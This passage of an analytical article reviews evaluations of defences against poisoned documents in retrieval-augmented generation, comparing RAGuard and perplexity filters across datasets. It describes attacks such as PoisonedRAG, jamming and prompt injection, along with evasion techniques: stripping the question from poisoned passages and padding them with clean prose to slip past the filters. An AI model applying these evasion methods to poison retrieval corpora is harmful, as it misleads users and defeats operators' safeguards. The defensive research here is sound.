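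The kind of text in a clean passage can also change halfway through, for example from a paragraph to a table. Splitting makes the scores less stable because each part is shorter, though the percentile thresholds account for this on average.

### The authors' results

Cheng and colleagues used Contriever as the retriever and planted five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions per dataset. They tested Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, plus versions of the first two with 5,000 extra entries rewritten by a language model. They ran four attacks: prompt injection (hidden instructions), Phantom's trigger attack, jamming (which makes the system refuse to answer) and PoisonedRAG. For PoisonedRAG, they assumed the attacker had full access to the retriever.

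| Attack | Natural Questions, poison missed | Natural Questions, clean removed | MS MARCO, poison missed | MS MARCO, clean removed | HotpotQA, poison missed | HotpotQA, clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4.3% | n/a | 2.5% | n/a | 6.3% |
| Prompt injection | 7.9% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Phantom | 8.4% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Jamming | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
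| PoisonedRAG | 3.8% | 2.8% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 9.9% |

The results on the two extended datasets were similar. The paper also reports a "detection accuracy" of 96.2% for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. It defines this as the share of all passages classified correctly, but in nearly every row the figure equals one minus the miss rate, so it does not reflect the clean passages removed.

Jamming was the easiest attack to catch, probably because the text of its documents is so unusual. *Machine Against the RAG*, which introduced the attack, measured an average perplexity of 291 for jamming documents under Llama 2, compared with 16 for the clean documents retrieved for the same questions.

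Without an attack, the filter removed 4.3% of clean passages rather than the intended 10%, probably because the two perplexity tests often flag the same passages, and perhaps also because retrieved passages are more predictable than randomly chosen ones. With 15 passages per question, the filter still removed about two clean passages for every three questions. Cheng and colleagues say that these were generally irrelevant or of low quality, but they give no measurements of relevance such as nDCG@10.

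Under PoisonedRAG, GPT-3.5 answered none of the questions correctly without a defence, and 97% to 100% with the RAGuard filter. With the filter on and no attack, it answered at least 99.8% correctly. However, answer accuracy in this test isn't very sensitive to the loss of clean documents. A filter based on whole-passage perplexity removed 19.7% of the clean passages from Natural Questions, and GPT-3.5 still answered every question correctly.

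The number of clean passages removed is also a poor guide to the harm. With no attack, TrustRAG, a defence that looks for clusters of similar passages, removed 20.5% of clean passages, almost the same share as the whole-passage filter, but the system then answered only 74.2% of the questions correctly. Relevant passages tend to resemble each other, so a filter that targets clusters may remove more of them. The two systems may also differ in other ways.

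Retrieving extra passages helps only if enough of them are useful. When the attacker planted more than seven poisoned passages per question, answers began to get worse even though the miss rate hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of relevant text, because most questions had at most five relevant clean passages. When a question has so few, losing even one of them can make the answer worse.

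Percentile thresholds adjust automatically to a different scoring model. When Cheng and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with two other language models, the miss rate for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions rose from 3.8% to 4.9% with one and 6.6% with the other, while the false positive rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.4%. With a fixed threshold, these rates could have changed much more.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee of accuracy, but it is too weak to be useful. Let p be the chance that a retrieved passage is poisoned and survives the filter. With five passages in the prompt, the guaranteed share of correct answers is 1 − exp(−5c), where c = p(½ − p)²/3. This share never exceeds about 3%, seemingly because the proof multiplies by p where it should divide.

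### How much does splitting help?

Cheng and colleagues compared their filter with one that scored whole passages. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the whole-passage filter missed 40.7% of the poisoned passages and removed 69.7% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting passages at random. The paper doesn't give that filter's threshold, so the result is hard to learn much from. Kim and colleagues caught 99.8% of their PoisonedRAG documents with a whole-document threshold and lost almost no ranking quality, though their poisoned documents may have been more garbled.

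Comparing two partial versions of RAGuard is fairer. Both use the similarity test, but one also checks the higher perplexity of the passage's two parts, while the other checks the perplexity of the whole passage.

| Dataset | Two parts, poison missed | Two parts, clean removed | Whole passage, poison missed | Whole passage, clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.5% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 13.3% |
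| MS MARCO | 8.0% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 16.3% | 26.4% | 16.9% |

Splitting the passages cut the miss rate by a factor of three to five, which is the paper's best evidence for splitting. False positive rates were similar except on MS MARCO, where splitting removed more clean passages.

The results for the partial versions of RAGuard don't fit the results for the full filter. RAGuard removes a passage that fails any test, so dropping a test can't increase the number it removes. But a version without the higher-score test removed 40.0% of the clean passages from Natural Questions, compared with 2.8% for the full filter. On MS MARCO, the perplexity tests alone caught 65.0% of the poisoned passages and the similarity test alone caught 20.2%. Together they could catch at most 85.2%, but the paper reports 92.4%. Either the thresholds changed between experiments or some of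 the figures are wrong, so the exact rates in both tables need independent confirmation.

### Attacks adapted to the filter

Cheng and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to evade the filter. In one, GPT-4 wrote text that would lead another model to the wrong answer. In the other, people rewrote the poisoned passages to look like clean ones. Across the five datasets, the filter missed 4.3% to 7.7% of the GPT-4 passages and 0.8% to 2.3% of those rewritten by people. It removed 2.6% to 10.0% of the clean passages, and at least 97% of answers were correct.

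These miss rates are surprisingly low. Fluent passages should pass both perplexity tests, so the similarity test would have to catch nearly all of them, but that test alone had missed 79.8% of the PoisonedRAG passages on MS MARCO. The authors don't explain why it would do so much better here. If the passages still opened with the question, they may have been unusually similar to it, but the authors don't report whether they did.

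Neither attack tested the filter very hard, because neither optimised its passages against the filter's scores. An attacker could estimate the thresholds from public Wikipedia text, keep both parts of a passage equally fluent, and make it just similar enough to the question to be retrieved. Kumar and Sahaym later re-implemented the filter and found that deleting the question from the front of PoisonedRAG's passages got most of them through.

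## How thresholds held up on four corpora: the re-evaluation of October 2026

In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter, RAGuard and eight other defences on four collections. They set the perplexity and RAGuard thresholds at percentiles of clean documents' scores. The perplexity filter removed almost no clean documents, but it caught no poisoned passages in two collections. RAGuard caught most of the poisoned passages until the researchers deleted the question from the front of each one.

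### Four small collections

The general collection was a sample of 24,295 documents from Natural Questions. The others held 21,000 medical documents, 24,991 financial ones and 33,530 pieces of legal contracts, each 150 words long. Kumar and Sahaym chose 100 questions for each collection, using 20 to set the thresholds, 40 to test the filters and 40 to train a filter of their own. A small MiniLM retriever fetched ten documents per question. This retriever gives every vector a length of 1, so the results don't show how well a norm filter works when vector lengths vary.

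The main attack was the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question. For the general collection, the researchers used the passages that Zou and colleagues had released. For the other three, they generated poisoned passages from a template, and these may be easier to detect than what a real attacker would write.

The perplexity threshold for each collection is the 99th percentile of scores among the clean documents retrieved for the 20 questions. There are at most 200 of these documents, so the threshold is the second-highest score, and one or two odd documents can change it a lot.

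The test samples are small too. Forty questions with ten documents each give 400 candidates per collection. Judging by the reported rates, only about 200 of these were clean in the general collection and about 100 in the legal one. The researchers repeated each test five times, but they retrieved nearly the same documents every time, so the repetition added little information. They also didn't check whether the clean documents the filters removed were relevant to the questions.

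### The perplexity filter at two thresholds

The table shows how the perplexity filter performed at the 99th-percentile threshold and how many poisoned documents it would miss at a looser threshold that removes 5% of the clean test documents.

| Collection | Clean removed, 99th percentile | Poison missed, 99th percentile | Poison missed, 5% of clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
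| Medical | 0.0% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Financial | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 0.0% | 55.1% | 39.2% |

On average, the filter removed 0.3% of clean documents, less than the intended 1%. With samples this small, the difference means little, since a single document is 0.5% of the general collection.

The percentile method therefore kept the false positive rate low, but the miss rate ranged from 6% to 100%. The 100% miss rate for the general collection is the most important figure in the table because it is the only one measured on poison that the attack's inventors wrote. It also supports their claim that perplexity can't detect this version of PoisonedRAG, a claim their own scores had left in doubt.

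The filter probably succeeded on the medical collection largely because of the template. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that GPT-2 could recognise their generated medical poison but not the original attackers' text.

An operator who sees a miss rate of 100% might remove more documents, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 5%. In the general collection, this would catch 19.1% of the poison, or about one of the five passages planted for each question, and the other four would still reach the prompt. If one question in 100 were under attack, the filter would remove about 50 clean documents for each poisoned one it caught.

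Loosening the threshold until it removed 5% of the clean documents would catch no poison in the financial collection, so at least 5% of the clean documents there must have had higher perplexity than every poisoned passage. The study doesn't describe these documents, but the collection comes from question sets about financial text and tables, and rows of figures are hard for a language model to predict. In the medical collection, where the filter already worked, the same change would catch only another 1.6% of the poison.

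The looser threshold helped most in the legal collection, where the miss rate fell by about 16 percentage points, but the filter still missed two in five poisoned passages. Changing the threshold moves the cutoff without changing the order of the scores, so if many clean documents score higher than the poisoned ones, the filter can't catch the poison without also removing those clean documents.

### Why a good AUROC can accompany a useless filter

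In the general collection, the perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.773, well above chance, yet it caught nothing at its threshold.

AUROC compares poisoned documents with all clean documents, including the very predictable ones that no sensible threshold would remove. A usable filter needs the poison to score higher than nearly all of the clean documents. Two invented filters show how much AUROC can hide:

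- With filter A, 60% of poisoned documents score above every clean document, and the other 40% score like ordinary clean ones. The AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The filter can catch 60% of the poison without removing a single clean document.
- With filter B, every poisoned document scores above 80% of the clean ones and below the remaining 20%. The AUROC is again 0.8, but the filter catches nothing until the operator accepts the loss of a fifth of the collection.

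The perplexity filter on the general collection was more like filter B.

Even the medical collection's AUROC of 0.993 does not by itself show that the filter worked. The same value could arise if 0.7% of clean documents scored above every poisoned one. At that rate, a filter on the full Natural Questions collection would remove about 18,800 clean passages before catching any poison. The filter is usable on the medical collection because it caught 93.8% of the poison and removed none of the clean test documents, which an operator can learn only from the two error rates.

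Researchers have found the same problem in other kinds of attack detection. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, warns that a detector with a high AUROC can miss most attacks of one type when few false alarms are allowed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real attack it found.

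### Deleting the question from the poison

RAGuard did much better than the perplexity filter on the general collection, missing only 19.1% of the poisoned passages. Every poisoned passage opens with the question, and one of RAGuard's tests looks for unusual similarity to the question, so Kumar and Sahaym suspected that RAGuard was mainly detecting the question. They deleted the question from the released passages, changed nothing else and ran the filters again.

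They also built a crude detector for comparison, which checks whether a document contains the user's question word for word. If no document does, it counts how many of the question's words appear in each one.

| Filter | With question: poison missed | With question: clean removed | Without question: poison missed | Without question: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
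| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Question check | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because at a false positive rate of 5% it would still have missed 79.6%. GPT-4's prose passes the perplexity tests, so RAGuard has little left to detect once the question is removed. With the question in place, the crude check caught more poisoned documents than RAGuard and removed fewer clean ones.

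In this collection of about 24,000 documents, leaving the question out reduced the share of the attacker's passages that the retriever returned from 99% to 93%. The attacker lost more in the much larger collection that Zou and colleagues used, but most of the attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knows that the operator uses RAGuard would probably accept these losses.

Even with the question in place, RAGuard did worse here than in the test by Cheng and colleagues, where it missed 3.8% of the poison. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version of the filter and used a different retriever and a smaller collection, any of which could explain the gap. They also set the similarity threshold from documents retrieved for other questions, which avoids the problem with randomly sampled passages.

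Across the four collections, RAGuard removed 9.8% of clean documents, close to the 10% that its three tests allow. Some of its advantage over the perplexity filter came from this larger allowance. On the medical collection, for example, RAGuard missed no poisoned documents but removed 11.5% of clean ones, while the perplexity filter missed 6.2% of poisoned documents and removed no clean ones.

Even an accurate filter could also leave the prompt empty if it doesn't fetch replacements for the documents it removes. In a separate test using its released code, TrustRAG, a cluster-based defence, removed 99% of the poison from Contriever's top five results when the poisoned passages contained the question. But all five results were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and filtering left the language model with no documents for 84 questions.

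### Padding the poison

The medical poison was also shorter than most clean documents. Its median length was 42 words, and every passage fell below the range that covers the middle 90% of clean documents. A detector that flags short documents by length alone would have caught all of them.

To find out which defences depended on length, Kumar and Sahaym padded each poisoned passage with sentences from clean documents until it was about as long as a typical document in the collection. The perplexity filter's miss rate rose from 6.2% to 36.1%. An earlier draft of the paper used this as its main example of a detector that fails when poisoned passages are longer.

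They then tried two other kinds of padding of the same length. One used the same clean sentences with the words shuffled, and the other used made-up words. If length were responsible, the filter should have done just as badly with these. Instead, it caught everything:

| Padding | Perplexity filter, poison missed | RAGuard, poison missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 0% |
| Clean sentences | 36.1% | 51.9% |
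| Clean sentences with words shuffled | 0% | 0% |
| Made-up words | 0% | 0% |

The explanation lies in how perplexity averages over a text. Suppose a poisoned passage has 40 tokens and a perplexity of 100. Adding 160 tokens of clean prose with a perplexity of 20 gives

(100⁴⁰ × 20¹⁶⁰)^(1/200) ≈ 28

and the passage now looks ordinary. If the added words are shuffled and have a perplexity of 1,000, the result is about 631, and any reasonable filter removes it. The padding's content had changed the scores, so Kumar and Sahaym withdrew their claim about perplexity and length.

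The withdrawn result is still a warning to operators, because an attacker can also pad planted passages with clean sentences. The retriever returned 84% of the passages padded this way. Given the miss rate, about 30% of the planted passages got past the perplexity filter and were retrieved. The attacker needs only some ordinary text on the subject, not access to the retriever or knowledge of the threshold.

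With a looser threshold, set for a false positive rate of 5%, the perplexity filter would have missed 9.2% of the padded passages instead of 36.1%. The passages missed at the old threshold still scored higher than most clean documents, so the AUROC fell only from 0.993 to 0.981. An operator who checked only the AUROC could easily have overlooked that the filter was missing six times as many poisoned passages as it did without padding.

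Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse, meaning that the filter still ranks documents fairly well but its threshold is in the wrong place. They distinguish it from signal collapse, in which poisoned and clean documents no longer differ in score, so no threshold can separate them. Their main example of calibration collapse is now the filter they trained themselves, which had learned to associate short length with poison. With shuffled padding, its AUROC was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its normal threshold and 32.1% at a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate.

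The results on the legal collection were less clear-cut. Clean padding raised the perplexity filter's miss rate from 55.1% to 77.5%, and shuffled padding lowered it to 24.7% instead of zero. One likely reason is that the legal poison was already longer, with a median of 85 words. Some passages were longer than the 150-word contract pieces, so they would have needed no padding.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

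A percentile threshold does not reflect how much harm a missed poisoned document would do. A hospital might accept many false removals to prevent one dangerous answer, while a film-recommendation service might not.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed how to derive a threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a document has probability p of being poisoned. Keeping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false removal. Removal is the cheaper choice when p is above

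threshold = 1 / (1 + cost of a miss / cost of a false removal)

If missing a poisoned document does nine times as much harm as removing a clean one, the threshold for removal is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance that the document is poisoned. Take 100 documents that each have a 12% chance of being poisoned, and count each false removal as 1 unit of harm. Keeping them all would do 12 × 9 = 108 units of harm on average, while removing them all would do 88. At 8%, keeping them would do 72 units and removing them 92. The operator should therefore remove the documents at 12%, even though each is probably clean. Elkan compares this to a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

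The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the documents given a 10% probability of being poisoned are poisoned. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions with unequal costs, also makes the point that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. Raw perplexity only ranks documents. It is never below 1, and the rule's threshold is always below 1, so an operator who applied the rule directly to perplexity would remove every document.

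An operator could convert perplexity into a probability that a document is poisoned by checking what share of documents at each level are poisoned. This requires labelled examples of poisoned documents, which a percentile threshold does not need. The conversion would also differ between collections, because a perplexity that is normal for a financial table could be strong evidence of poisoning among medical abstracts.

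The probabilities also depend on how common poisoned documents are. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their trained filter on candidates, 34.3% of which were poisoned. Suppose the filter gives a document a 50% probability of being poisoned. If only 1% of an operator's candidates are poisoned, Elkan's formula for adjusting to a new rate reduces that probability to 1.9%. This is below the 10% threshold, so the operator should keep the document.

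This adjustment assumes that poisoned and clean documents look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. Kumar and Sahaym tried it and scored the results by a weighted total of mistakes, in which one false removal counts as 1. The adjustment didn't reduce that total in any of the three collections they report, and in the legal collection the total rose from 200 to 325 per 1,000 questions.

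*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) sets the threshold another way, by trying many on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan also recommends finding the threshold by experiment when a model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. This works with perplexity, but the result depends heavily on the examples.

Kumar and Sahaym fitted a cost-based threshold to perplexity for the padded legal poison, which reduced the cost per 1,000 questions from 50,100 to 3,725. Their figures imply that a miss cost ten times as much as a false removal and that about 65% of the retrieved documents were poisoned. Under those conditions, removing every document would have cost about 3,500, slightly less than using the fitted threshold. The researchers describe a filter that blocks this much clean text as a closed door rather than a detector. In a system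 where most questions are not under attack, the same threshold would remove far too much clean text.

### What 21 evaluations reported

Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. Eight gave a false positive rate at the threshold the defence used, and twelve did not. The other evaluated a defence that doesn't remove documents, so the rate doesn't apply. Only one of the 21 reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

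A low miss rate is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because a filter can miss few poisoned documents by removing nearly everything. A target false positive rate is not a good substitute for a measured one. The paper that introduced the embedding filter DRS gave only its target of 1%, checked on the same documents used to set the threshold, and DRS's false positive rate in the re-evaluation was far higher.

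The survey also recorded how each team had made its poisoned documents. In eight evaluations, the documents contained the question. In five, they had some other giveaway, such as a sentence repeated up to ten times. In one of these five, the clean documents were all 100 words long and the poisoned ones mostly between 119 and 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used poisoned documents with neither the question nor another giveaway, and Kumar and Sahaym couldn't determine what the other six had used.

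Three of the 21 teams had described or run a test with the question removed. All three reported how often the attack succeeded, but none reported how many clean documents the defence removed in that test.
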